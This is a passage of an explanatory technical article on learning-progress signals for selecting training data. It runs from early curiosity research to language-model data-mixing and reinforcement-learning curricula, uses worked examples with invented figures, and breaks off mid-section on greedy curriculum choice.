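# How learning-progress signals fail when they choose training data

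## What is a learning-progress signal?

A learning-progress signal is a number that estimates how much a machine-learning model is improving, or has recently improved, on a given piece of training data. Engineers use it to decide what the model should train on next. A model gains nothing from data it already knows or data that has no pattern, so a signal that identified the data in between would make training more efficient. The idea comes from research on curiosity in artificial agents in the early 1990s, and engineers now use later versions of it to help choose training data for language models.

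Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. A loss function scores the prediction, giving worse predictions a higher loss. For models that predict text, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 0.69 if it was one half. In each training step, the training program takes a small batch of samples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest) and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The learner is the model being trained. The selector is the rule, or sometimes a second model, that decides which data the learner trains on next. The simplest selector picks data at random.

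Learning progress, in its basic form, is the fall in the learner's loss between two points in training. Write L(x, θ) for the loss on data x when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters at the later point. Then

progress(x) = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′).

The number is positive if the learner got better at x, zero if nothing changed, and negative if it got worse, which happens when training on other material makes a network forget. Prediction error is the current loss on x, whereas progress is how much that loss has fallen.

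### Mastered, random and learnable data

Suppose a learner trains in equal shares on three sources. One is the alphabet recited in order, which it has already mastered. Another is a stream of letters drawn at random with the frequencies of English. The learner knows the frequencies, and no further training can tell it which letter comes next, so all the loss that remains is irreducible noise. The last source is a set of two-digit additions, which it can learn. Every 1,000 steps an engineer measures the loss on a new sample from each source and gets these invented figures:

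| Source | Step 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random letters (noise) | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.91 | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.87 |
| Additions (learnable) | 1.90 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A selector that follows prediction error picks the random letters at every check, because their loss is always the highest. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that cannot stop watching a TV showing static.

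A selector that follows learning progress compares the differences between neighbouring columns. The loss on the additions falls by 0.50, then 0.60, 0.40 and 0.18, while the change for the alphabet stays at zero and the change for the random letters varies between −0.03 and +0.03. So the selector picks the additions four times in a row. At the fifth check, the loss on the additions falls by only 0.02 and the loss on the random letters happens to fall by 0.03, so the selector picks the random letters, which are noise. This error occurs because real progress shrinks as the learner masters a source, but the random variation in the measurement does not.

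### From curious agents to curricula

The earliest curious agents followed prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber's first designs, from 1990, rewarded an agent whenever its model of the world was wrong, in the hope that the model would improve and the agent would then move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a flaw in this approach. In the random parts of a world, the model never improves, so the agent keeps being rewarded. Schmidhuber instead rewarded changes in the model's estimated reliability. One network predicted how the environment would react, and a second learned to estimate how reliable those predictions were. The agent's reward was the change in that estimate after each new observation, and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, found the actions that earned the most reward. The signal in the experiment was thus a change in *estimated*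 reliability, not a directly measured difference in loss. In an artificial world of 100 states, some random and some not, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. That is a best case from a small simulation, but Schmidhuber concluded that the same principle should help to "select appropriate training examples for any kind of learning system".

A robot that does several different things poses a problem that the small simulation avoided. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to stare at a white wall. Its error drops sharply, which looks like learning, but only because the wall is easier to predict. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) addressed this by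 measuring progress within regions of experience. Their algorithm keeps splitting the space of situations and actions into smaller regions, each with its own predictor and list of past errors. It then compares the average of roughly the last 25 errors in a region with the same average taken 15 experiences earlier. The robot usually takes the action whose region shows the largest drop in average error.

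They tested the method in a set-up close to the three sources above, using a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that responded to sounds. Sounds in one band made the toy move at random. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so its distance was always about zero. In the remaining band, the toy stood still and its distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds in a complicated but learnable way. After some 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy band and later on the complicated one, and it rarely chose the random one. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the complicated band about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, however, because the other was still concentrating on the easy band. A third version, which sought the largest expected error, spent its time in uninteresting situations.

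In both experiments an agent chose its actions, and the data followed from them. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) moved to choosing training data directly in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*. From a fixed set of tasks, a bandit algorithm (a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs) selected which task would supply the next batch. Its reward after each training step was the network's measured progress divided by the time the batch took. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, a selector that used the fall in loss on the batch just trained on learned faster than uniform sampling and completed more tasks. The paper's most striking result, a target task solved in about half the time, came from a different signal, which measured growth in the network's complexity rather than a fall in loss. Graves and colleagues called uniform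 sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark", and several of their signals failed to beat it.

### What goes into a signal

Schmidhuber, Oudeyer and colleagues, and Graves and colleagues all rewarded improvement, but each used a different formula to compute it. In *The Curious U*, a review of psychological theories of curiosity, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have used the term "learning progress" inconsistently and that it has no canonical specification. Anyone who builds a signal has to make at least four choices, and two signals that differ in any one of them can select different data for a learner.

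A learning-progress signal requires a choice of what to measure. Loss is the usual choice, but on many tasks it is more useful to measure whether an attempt succeeded. The selector can then track the solve rate, the fraction of attempts that succeed, and count a rise in it as progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan call this competence progress and distinguish it from progress in prediction, since the ability to predict what will happen in a situation may have little to do with the ability to bring about a chosen result. Choosing tasks by competence progress is easy to confuse with choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty. Ten and colleagues separate the two with a display that flips at random between black and white. A learner that guesses the next colour will be right half the time however long it plays, so a rule that favours intermediate success keeps choosing this task, while a rule that favours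 *rising* success stops choosing it. The two rules agree when success follows an S-shaped curve, because such a curve is steepest in the middle. If success instead rises fastest at the start and then levels off, progress is greatest on the newest tasks.

Information gain is how far a learner's probabilities over a set of hypotheses move when it sees a sample (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one). Compression progress is the number of bits that an improved model saves in encoding everything the agent has observed so far. Schmidhuber (2008) based a general theory of curiosity on it in *Driven by Compression Progress*. His example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that shortens the description of many falling apples. An event with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so a fall in loss is also a saving in bits.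 But a full account of compression also counts the length of the model itself, whereas learning progress ignores model size and works with any loss function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, conclude that information gain, learning progress and compression progress overlap considerably, but that none of them contains the others.

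Another option is to measure how much the model's parameters change, rather than using its outputs. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) argue for this in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* because loss gives an incomplete view of learning. Loss can stay flat for a long time before it improves abruptly, and a signal based on falling loss would show no progress during the plateau. They treat error, change in loss and change in parameters as proxies for something nobody can measure directly. But parameter change can mislead too, because in the simplest learners each update is proportional to the error, so a noisy target keeps changing the parameters. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 curiosity rewards on a test bed with unlearnable, drifting and easy targets. They found that simple measures of the amount of learning, including parameter change,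 worked well if each predictor lowered its own learning rate when it could make no progress.

A learning-progress signal also depends on which data the loss is measured on. Graves and colleagues set out the main options: the batch the learner has just trained on, a fresh batch from the same task, a batch from the one task that matters in the end, or a batch from a task picked at random from the whole set. Measuring on the batch just used takes the least computation, but it overstates progress. A small training step moves the parameters by −αg, where g is the gradient on the batch and α is the step size, and this lowers the loss on that batch by about α‖g‖². The average fall across the whole task is only about α‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the mean gradient over the task. Since the average of ‖g‖² equals ‖ḡ‖² plus the variance of g, the measure overstates progress by about α times that variance on average.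 For the random letters ḡ is zero, but each step still fits the chance patterns in its own batch a little, so noise looks like a source of steady progress. A fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but gives a more erratic estimate. Measuring on the final task comes closest to what the engineer wants, but it is erratic too, and early in training it can miss the value of easier tasks that prepare the learner for the hard one. Measuring on the batch just used gave the most consistent of the loss-based signals that Graves and colleagues tried, so on their tasks the benefit of a steadier estimate apparently outweighed the bias.

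The window is the stretch of training between the two measurements. Schmidhuber's early formula compared the model just before and just after a single experience, which Oudeyer and colleagues criticised as too sensitive to chance fluctuations. Ten and colleagues note that a short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one needs more data and more time. In the invented figures, a window of 2,000 steps would have prevented the slip at step 5,000, because over those steps the additions gained 0.20 and the random letters 0.02. But with the same window, the additions would still show healthy progress well after the model had stopped improving on them.

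The last choice is whether to keep the sign of the change. If the selector keeps it, a source that the learner is forgetting scores below zero and gets less training, which is often the opposite of what the learner needs. Absolute learning progress uses only the size of the change, so forgetting also raises the score and the selector returns to the material. But jitter then no longer cancels out. The five changes in the random letters average 0.006 with their signs and 0.022 without. Blad and colleagues used an unsigned signal as one of their comparisons. A version in Schmidhuber's 1991 paper avoids the jitter problem by averaging the changes in the model's output before taking the absolute value, so that random changes in opposite directions largely cancel.

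### Selection strength

How much harm a flaw in a signal causes depends on selection strength, which is how hard the selector optimises for the signal. Selection strength has roughly three levels.

The mildest use of the signal is to reweight a fixed pool, where the selector only changes how often each sample appears. Blad and colleagues mention methods that weight the samples of a fixed dataset by the size of their gradients. If the three sources make up equal thirds of a pool and a faulty score doubles the weight of the random letters, their share rises from a third to a half and the additions drop to a quarter. The learner wastes time on the random letters, but it still trains on all three sources.

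Steering the selection during training is stronger, because the scores come from the learner's current state and the choices then change that state. This loop can correct itself. Once the learner has mastered the additions, their score falls and the selector moves on. But the loop cannot correct a score that training does not lower, such as the apparent progress on noise when progress is measured on the batch the learner has just trained on. Graves and colleagues reserved 5 per cent of their draws for uniform sampling across tasks. With three sources, that rule would still let one source take almost 97 per cent of the training.

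The strongest level is generating data in order to score well on the signal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a cycle in which a system learns from its data, uses what it has learned to produce new data or tasks, and then learns from those. They point out that the usual measures of progress don't suit this cycle, because they are available only after training, while a generator has to choose beforehand. It therefore needs to forecast progress, which is hard to learn because measuring the actual progress from one choice may take a full training phase, and the result changes as the learner improves. A generator also isn't limited to an existing pool of data. Reweighting can only overuse samples that somebody thought worth collecting, whereas a model that writes its own data can produce samples that score high but have no other value.

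## Which progress signals are used to choose data for language models?

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It often then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Selectors for these stages use four main kinds of score: changes in the loss over time, the gap between the learner's loss and a reference model's, the solve rate, and the effect of a sample on the loss over a target set. A target set is a collection of held-out problems that represent what the learner should become good at. Some of these scores measure improvement, while others measure only how hard the data currently is. A short calculation shows how they are related.

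### The effect of one training step

Suppose the learner takes one step of size η on a sample x. Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss on x, so that the parameters move from θ to θ′ = θ − ηg(x). If the step is small, the loss on any data y changes almost linearly, and the fall is

L(y, θ) − L(y, θ′) ≈ η g(y)·g(x).

The dot is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive if they point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions. Taking y to be the sample itself, and then the target set T, gives

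fall in loss on x ≈ η‖g(x)‖²

fall in loss on T ≈ η g(T)·g(x) = η‖g(T)‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients.

The fall in loss on x is never negative, so every sample looks useful if the selector scores it on itself. The samples with the longest gradients look most useful. These tend to be the ones the learner predicts worst, which can easily include questions with wrong answers. This score ignores the angle φ between the sample's gradient and the target's gradient. Since cos φ is at most 1, the length of the sample's gradient limits how much the sample could lower the target loss, but the angle determines how much of that reduction occurs and whether the loss rises instead. Graves and colleagues tested ‖g(x)‖² as a signal called "gradient prediction gain", and on one of their tasks it did much worse than uniform sampling.

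The formula is also symmetric in x and y, so a small step on x lowers the target loss by as much as an equal step on the target set would lower the loss on x. Excess loss depends on a version of this symmetry.

### Six invented questions

We can compare the families using a learner that should become good at arithmetic and a pool of six questions. The learner answers without writing out any working, so its solve rate p is the probability it gives to the right answer, and its loss is −ln p. One of the questions is about a coin toss, and the coin is tossed again each time the question is asked. All the figures are invented.

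| Question | Earlier loss | Loss now | Reference model's loss | Solve rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 9 − 4 (partly forgotten) | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 37 + 48 (half learned) | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Coin toss (noise) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A capital city (off target) | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 214 × 36 (barely started) | 4.83 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

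### Changes in loss over time

The most literal measure of learning progress is the first column minus the second. The capital city ranks first with a fall of 1.10, followed by 37 + 48 with 0.29 and 214 × 36 with 0.22. The mastered sum and the coin score zero, and 9 − 4 scores −0.18.

Graves and colleagues call this difference "prediction gain" when it is measured on the batch just used. When it is measured on a new batch, they call it "self prediction gain" if the batch comes from the same task, "target prediction gain" if it comes from the final task, and "mean prediction gain" if it comes from a random task. The size of these values changes during training, so the researchers clipped each one to the 20th–80th percentile range of past values and rescaled it to between −1 and 1.

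All of these gains measure past improvement, but choosing data well depends on what more training would do. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) presents absolute learning progress, which also counts forgetting, as a partial remedy. Taking the absolute value gives 9 − 4 a score of 0.18 and moves it from last place to fourth, just behind the multiplication.

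Two methods for language models use the history of the loss but don't reward a fall in it. Prakriya, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy*, describe their Learn-Focus-Review method as adapting to the model's learning progress. It ranks blocks of 1,024 tokens by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. In the Learn phase, the model trains on random blocks while the program records their perplexities. In the Focus phase it trains only on the harder blocks, and in the Review phase it returns to the whole dataset. GPT-2 models made one pass over all the data, one over the hardest 50 per cent, another over all the data and then five over the hardest 30 per cent. For a Llama model that saw its data only once, the researchers grouped the data into seven clusters and focused on the three hardest.

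Prakriya and colleagues had a good reason for including the Review phase. When they tracked blocks under ordinary random sampling, perplexity rose and then fell at least once for 78.5 per cent of blocks in the Llama model and 25 per cent in GPT-2. But the method ranks blocks only by their level of perplexity, not by how it changes. If the Focus phase kept the hardest half of the six questions, it would keep the multiplication, the capital city and the coin toss, and drop the subtraction that the learner is forgetting.

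Evolved Sampling does use changes in loss, but with the opposite sign. In *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling*, Cheng, Li and Bian (2025) give each sample a weight w and a running average s of its losses ℓ:

w(t) = β₁ s(t−1) + (1 − β₁) ℓ(t)

s(t) = β₂ s(t−1) + (1 − β₂) ℓ(t).

At each step the selector draws a large batch at random, then picks a smaller one from it with probability proportional to w. Rearranging the two lines shows that w is an average of past losses plus (β₂ − β₁) times a weighted sum of past changes in loss. If β₂ is larger than β₁, a rising loss adds to the weight and a falling loss reduces it. With β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.9 and each running average starting at the earlier loss in the table, the capital city's running average becomes 2.19, but its weight is only 1.75 because its loss fell. The loss for 9 − 4 rose, so its weight is 0.20, above its running average of 0.13.

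One selector continues with a sample when its loss falls, while another moves on. Cheng and colleagues argue that a learner benefits less from a sample it keeps fitting well, and that the extra term also steadies the weights when losses fluctuate. The argument for learning progress is that the loss will probably keep falling. Which is right depends on how much further the learner can reduce the loss, and the difference between two past losses doesn't show that.

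A fitted curve can supply an estimate of it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, divide the training data into domains, such as web pages, code and encyclopaedia articles, and repeatedly fit a curve to each domain's loss during training:

L(n) = ε + βn^(−α),

where n is the number of samples so far, ε is the estimated irreducible loss and α sets how fast the rest disappears. The slope of this curve gives the expected fall in loss per additional sample,

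−dL/dn = α (L − ε) / n.

That is a forecast of learning progress rather than a record of it. For a stream of random letters whose loss stays at 2.90, the fitted ε would be near 2.90 and the forecast near zero. The forecast only has to hold briefly, because the program soon fits the curve again. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the whole procedure added less than 0.4 per cent to the training time.

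A domain's loss can fall because of training on other domains. Jiang and colleagues therefore also give each domain a credit score that grows with its share of recent training data, so a domain the learner has hardly seen gets little credit for its own improvement. They call this a simple heuristic, and it doesn't identify which domain caused the fall.

*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes a newer method for whole domains that again uses the current level of the loss. It keeps the data mixture fixed and changes how strongly each domain's loss counts in the update. The weights follow an inverse-square-root rule based on running domain losses, so a domain with four times the loss of another gets half the weight. Evolved Sampling and Learn-Focus-Review both favour high losses instead, so researchers don't agree even on whether a high current loss should make data count more or less.

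### Excess loss over a reference model

Excess loss compares the learner with a second model instead of with its own past. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues derived the best-known version, RHO-LOSS, in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2022). They began with the sample that would most reduce the loss on a holdout set, meaning data kept out of training. Training on every candidate to find out would cost far too much. For an ideal Bayesian learner, however, Bayes' rule gives an exact equality: the amount by which a sample lowers the total loss on the holdout set is the amount by which the holdout set would lower the loss on the sample. This is the symmetry of the inner product again, without the restriction to small steps. The selector can then leave the candidates alone and compare two losses on each of them:

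score(x) = L(x; training data so far) − L(x; training data so far and holdout set).

Three approximations make the score practical. The models are ordinary neural networks rather than Bayesian ones. The reference model trains on the holdout set alone, so the program needs to compute its losses only once. It can also be much smaller than the learner. In one experiment the reference model reached only 62 per cent accuracy and trained for 37 times fewer steps than the models it guided. The formula becomes

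RHO-LOSS(x) = learner's loss on x − reference model's loss on x.

At each step, the selector draws a large batch at random and keeps the highest-scoring samples, by default the top tenth. Mastered samples score low because the learner's loss on them is low, and noisy samples score low because both losses are high.

The second approximation changes what the score measures. In the exact version, both models have seen the learner's training data, so the difference isolates what the holdout set adds. In the practical version, the difference also includes everything else that separates the two models. The score is then best understood as an estimate of how much remains to be learned, calculated as a level minus an estimated floor.

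In the slope formula from Jiang and colleagues, progress per sample is the reducible loss, L − ε, multiplied by the learning speed α and divided by n. Suppose two domains have the same n and are both 0.5 above their floors, but α is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other. A selector that follows excess loss treats them alike, although the loss in the first is falling four times as fast.

In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) selected individual tokens to train Rho-1. They first tracked the loss on each token while a small model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly for only 26 per cent of tokens. It stayed low for 51 per cent, stayed high for 11 per cent and rose for 12 per cent. They then trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. For every token in the larger collection, they calculated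 the excess loss, which is the learner's loss minus the reference model's loss. The learner reads all the text, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss count towards the update. These are the top 60 per cent for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and the top 70 per cent for one with 7 billion.

Choosing the reference model's training text therefore amounts to choosing what the learner should learn. In the table, the reference model predicts capital cities well, so the capital city has an excess loss of 0.98. A reference model trained only on arithmetic might do no better than the learner on that question, and the capital city's excess loss would then fall to about zero.

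DoReMi applies excess loss to whole domains. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, work in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and adjust the domain weights as it learns. At each step the program computes the average excess loss λ for each domain, counting negative values on single tokens as zero. It multiplies the domain's weight by e^λ, rescales the weights to sum to 1 and mixes in a uniform share of 0.1 per cent.
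3. Average the weights over the whole run and train the large model on that fixed mixture.

The procedure aims for the best possible performance on the worst domain, measured relative to the reference model. On the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains, it raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 per cent and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. Those weights came from a proxy model with 280 million parameters, but a proxy with one billion parameters gave the most weight to a different set of web pages. The large model never affects its own mixture, so it trains with domain weights that reflect what a much smaller model still had to learn.

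Counting negative token values as zero gives random text a small positive score, much as absolute learning progress does. The proxy and the reference model differ on such text by small chance amounts in both directions, and only the positive differences are kept. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the domain weights also oscillate violently during the proxy's training, and proposes inferring them with Bayesian statistics instead.

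Later methods change the baseline. According to a survey, *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), Sheared LLaMA dispenses with the reference model and predicts each domain's reference loss from a fitted scaling law. Velocitune does the same and then divides the remaining gap by the gap at the start of training:

V = (loss now − reference loss) / (initial loss − reference loss).

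V is the fraction of the initial gap between the learner's loss and the reference loss that still remains. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the learner matches the reference loss, so 1 − V measures cumulative progress since the start. It doesn't show whether the learner is still improving.

### Solve rates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner writes several answers to the same question, and a program typically gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this stage, computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

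If a model solves a question with probability p, the probability that a group of G answers is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5, but 43 per cent at p = 0.9 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) gave a small untrained model eight attempts at each of 37,970 mathematics questions. The model got all eight right or all eight wrong on 51.4 per cent of the questions.

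Selectors in this family favour questions with mixed results. They usually score each question by the variance of its reward, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on that question. The score is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) call this score learnability in *LILO*. They draw four times as many questions as they need, have the learner try each one eight times, and train it on the quarter with the highest scores.

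The link to improvement is again a first-order argument. A small step raises the expected reward by about the step size times the squared length of the reward gradient. This is a self-score, because the same questions produce the gradient and measure the gain. Assuming that certain terms are uncorrelated, Foster and colleagues prove that this squared length is at most the variance, p(1 − p), times a factor that depends on how strongly the learner's answers respond to its parameters. A question with low variance therefore can't help much, but high variance doesn't guarantee that a question will help. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound, in which improvement is at least proportional to the variance. However, it assumes that the squared gradient length is at least a constant times the variance, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove.

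GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the argument. Foster and colleagues find that this division removes the variance from their bound. Koyluoglu proves that the absolute advantages in a mixed group add up to 2√(G(G − 1)) times the standard deviation of its rewards, which depends on p. The two results are compatible because the *squared* advantages in a mixed group always add up to G − 1. In a group of eight, the absolute advantages sum to about 7.5 if four answers are right and about 5 if only one is. The even split therefore has about 50% more total weight in the update, although its variance is more than twice as large.

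In all these versions, p(1 − p) measures the learner's current results, not how they are changing. Koyluoglu says that the method follows reward spread and not learning progress. The two differ on a question that the learner still fails but is starting to learn, such as 214 × 36 in the table, where the loss is falling but p(1 − p) is only 0.01. The coin toss has the highest possible p(1 − p), and further training won't change that.

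Much of the recent work tries to estimate p, the solve rate, with little compute. Some selectors filter the pool before training. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, generates the answers first, discards the groups with identical rewards and continues until the batch is full. The discarded answers take as much compute to generate as the others, so several newer selectors predict the results instead. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each question's solve rate, along with its uncertainty, and chooses the questions with the highest expected p(1 − p). Koyluoglu objects that in a run of 250 steps the average question comes up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, too rarely to update a separate estimate for each question. Koyluoglu's method therefore sorts the questions into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and learns which bins currently give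 mixed results. The uncertainty about an unused bin grows with time, so the selector eventually tries it again.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted solve rate near one half can be misleading. A predictor that can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones may give them all a solve rate of one half, although none of them produces mixed results. Goldilocks therefore trains its selector to predict the variation in rewards directly.

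*DARE* (2026) makes selection strength adjustable. It samples questions from a symmetric Beta distribution, weighting each one by p(1 − p) raised to the power κ/2, where p is the question's estimated solve rate. At κ = 0 all questions are equally likely, and at κ = 2 the weight equals the variance. Larger values concentrate training on questions with p near one half, without excluding any whose p is strictly between 0 and 1. Unlike *DARE*, *PAC* (2026) measures progress directly. It scores each group of tasks, such as mathematics, code or logic puzzles, by a learnability term based on advantages and a separate term for progress in reward.

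### Loss reduction on a target set

The remaining family scores a sample by g(T)·g(x), its first-order effect on the target loss. This quantity is called gradient alignment, and it forecasts progress on the data that the engineer cares about. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, start from the definition

U = L(T, θ) − L(T, θ′),

where θ′ are the parameters after one step on the chosen batch. They then approximate what each candidate x would add to U:

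U(x) ≈ η u(x)·g(T) − η² u(x)·G.

Here u(x) is the sample's gradient after the optimiser has reshaped it, and G is the sum of the reshaped gradients of the samples already chosen for the batch. The first term measures alignment, and the second penalises redundancy by lowering the score of a sample that pushes the parameters in a direction the batch already covers. An exact penalty would need the curvature of the target loss, which Wang and colleagues replace with the identity matrix to keep the calculation practical.

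The reshaping matters because large models rarely train by plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Suppose a model with two parameters has g(x) = (4, 1) and g(T) = (1, −2). The inner product is 4 − 2 = 2, so x appears to help. If the optimiser divides the first component of g(x) by 4, the update follows (1, 1) instead. The inner product is then 1 − 2 = −1, so training on x would raise the target loss.

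Wang and colleagues build the target set by retrieving the pretraining documents that most resemble a set of benchmark questions, since gradients from the questions were noisy. OPUS scores each candidate on its first 512 tokens and compresses the gradients, which keeps the additional computation to 4.7 per cent. It then samples candidates with probability proportional to e^(U/τ), where U is the candidate's score and a larger τ means a weaker preference for high scores. It samples rather than taking the highest scores because a small batch of target documents gives an imperfect gradient direction.

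Reinforcement learning has similar methods. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) criticises learnability-based selectors because they ignore whether training on one domain helps the others. *Actor-Curator* (2026) defines the selector's goal as the expected reward over a fixed distribution of evaluation problems. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) distinguish how much learning signal a batch of questions gives from how relevant it is to the evaluation, and find that one can't substitute for the other.

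Of the four families, this one comes closest to measuring the progress that matters, but it covers only the next training step. A sample that teaches something the learner will need later may score zero because its gradient is at right angles to the current target gradient.

### Where the rankings differ

To score the six questions on gradients, we assume that each question's gradient has length 1 − p, as in a simple logistic model. We also assume that the target gradient has length 0.5, and that the cosine of the angle between it and each question's gradient is 0.8 for the two additions, 0.6 for the subtraction, 0.2 for the multiplication, and 0 for the capital city and the coin. We leave out the step size η because it is the same for every question. Ranks are in brackets.

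| Question | Fall in loss | Excess loss | p(1 − p) | Target score g(T)·g(x) | Self-score ‖g(x)‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 0.00 (4=) | 0.00 (5=) | 0.02 (5) | 0.01 (4) | 0.00 (6) |
| 9 − 4 | −0.18 (6) | 0.27 (4) | 0.19 (4) | 0.08 (3) | 0.06 (5) |
| 37 + 48 | 0.29 (2) | 0.46 (3) | 0.24 (2) | 0.16 (1) | 0.16 (4) |
| Coin toss | 0.00 (4=) | 0.00 (5=) | 0.25 (1) | 0.00 (5=) | 0.25 (3) |
| Capital city | 1.10 (1) | 0.98 (2) | 0.21 (3) | 0.00 (5=) | 0.49 (2) |
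| 214 × 36 | 0.22 (3) | 3.69 (1) | 0.01 (6) | 0.10 (2) | 0.98 (1) |

Each family of signals ranks a different question first. The fall in loss ranks the capital city first, which the learner is picking up quickly but doesn't need. Excess loss ranks the multiplication first because the learner has the most left to learn there. That could suit a long training run but not a short one, because the score doesn't include the speed of learning. The solve rate ranks the coin toss first and the multiplication last. Only the target score ranks 37 + 48 first, because somebody specified arithmetic as the target. The self-score ranks the coin toss above 37 + 48, since a surprising answer produces a large gradient whether or not there is anything to learn from it.

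Every other score in the table ranks the half-forgotten subtraction higher than the fall in loss does.

### What laboratories report using

Published pretraining recipes mostly fix the data before training starts. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, write that most large pipelines filter or reweight their documents once, in advance. According to *Beyond Data Schedule*, practical recipes now begin with broad text and add curated, specialised data in later stages. Online selectors may have been adopted slowly partly because they are inconvenient. Jiang and colleagues observe that most of them need additional models or changes to the training code, so few teams have tried them. Researchers at large companies have worked on such methods, including DoReMi at Google DeepMind, Rho-1 at Microsoft and OPUS at Alibaba, but those papers describe research experiments, not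 recipes for commercial models.

Selection by solve rate is better established. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, in which a question has no effect if the model's answers to it are all right or all wrong, even if it isn't filtered out. McKenzie and colleagues describe DAPO's practice of discarding such questions as one of the most widely used approaches. This selection is very mild because DAPO keeps any question with at least one right and one wrong answer.

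## When is it right to train on whatever has improved fastest?

Training on whatever has improved fastest relies on two assumptions: that the next unit of training should go to the task where it would bring the largest gain, and that recent gains show which task that is. Either can fail while the other holds. Picking the task with the largest next gain can be a bad choice even when every next gain is known exactly, and where it is the right rule, the recent gains used to apply it may be out of date.

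### Conditions for greedy choice

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel treat a curriculum as a series of decisions, each of which gives the next unit of training to one task. The aim is to maximise final performance summed over all tasks, with each task m weighted by its importance w(m). Final performance is initial performance plus every change along the way, so this is equivalent to maximising total weighted progress, which is a good reason to care about learning progress. But the total includes progress on every task at every step, whereas most selectors use only a task's own progress over the next step.

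Write G(k | m) for the expected gain on task k if the next unit of training goes to task m. A greedy selector picks the task with the largest G(m | m). Pappalardo and colleagues show that this choice is optimal if three conditions hold together:

- Equal importance: every task has the same weight.
- No side effects: training on one task does not immediately change the expected performance on any other.
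- No after-effects: training on a task does not change how much the learner can expect to gain from later training.

If tasks differ in importance but the other conditions hold, the selector only has to multiply by the weight and pick the task with the largest

w(m) G(m | m).

Suppose a unit of training on capital cities would raise the solve rate there by 0.06, and a unit on addition would raise its solve rate by 0.04. The greedy selector picks capital cities. But if addition matters twice as much, the gains weighted by importance are 0.06 and 0.08, so addition is the better choice.

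If training on one task affects the others, the selector has to add up the gains everywhere:

G(m | m) + Σ G(k | m), summed over all other tasks k.

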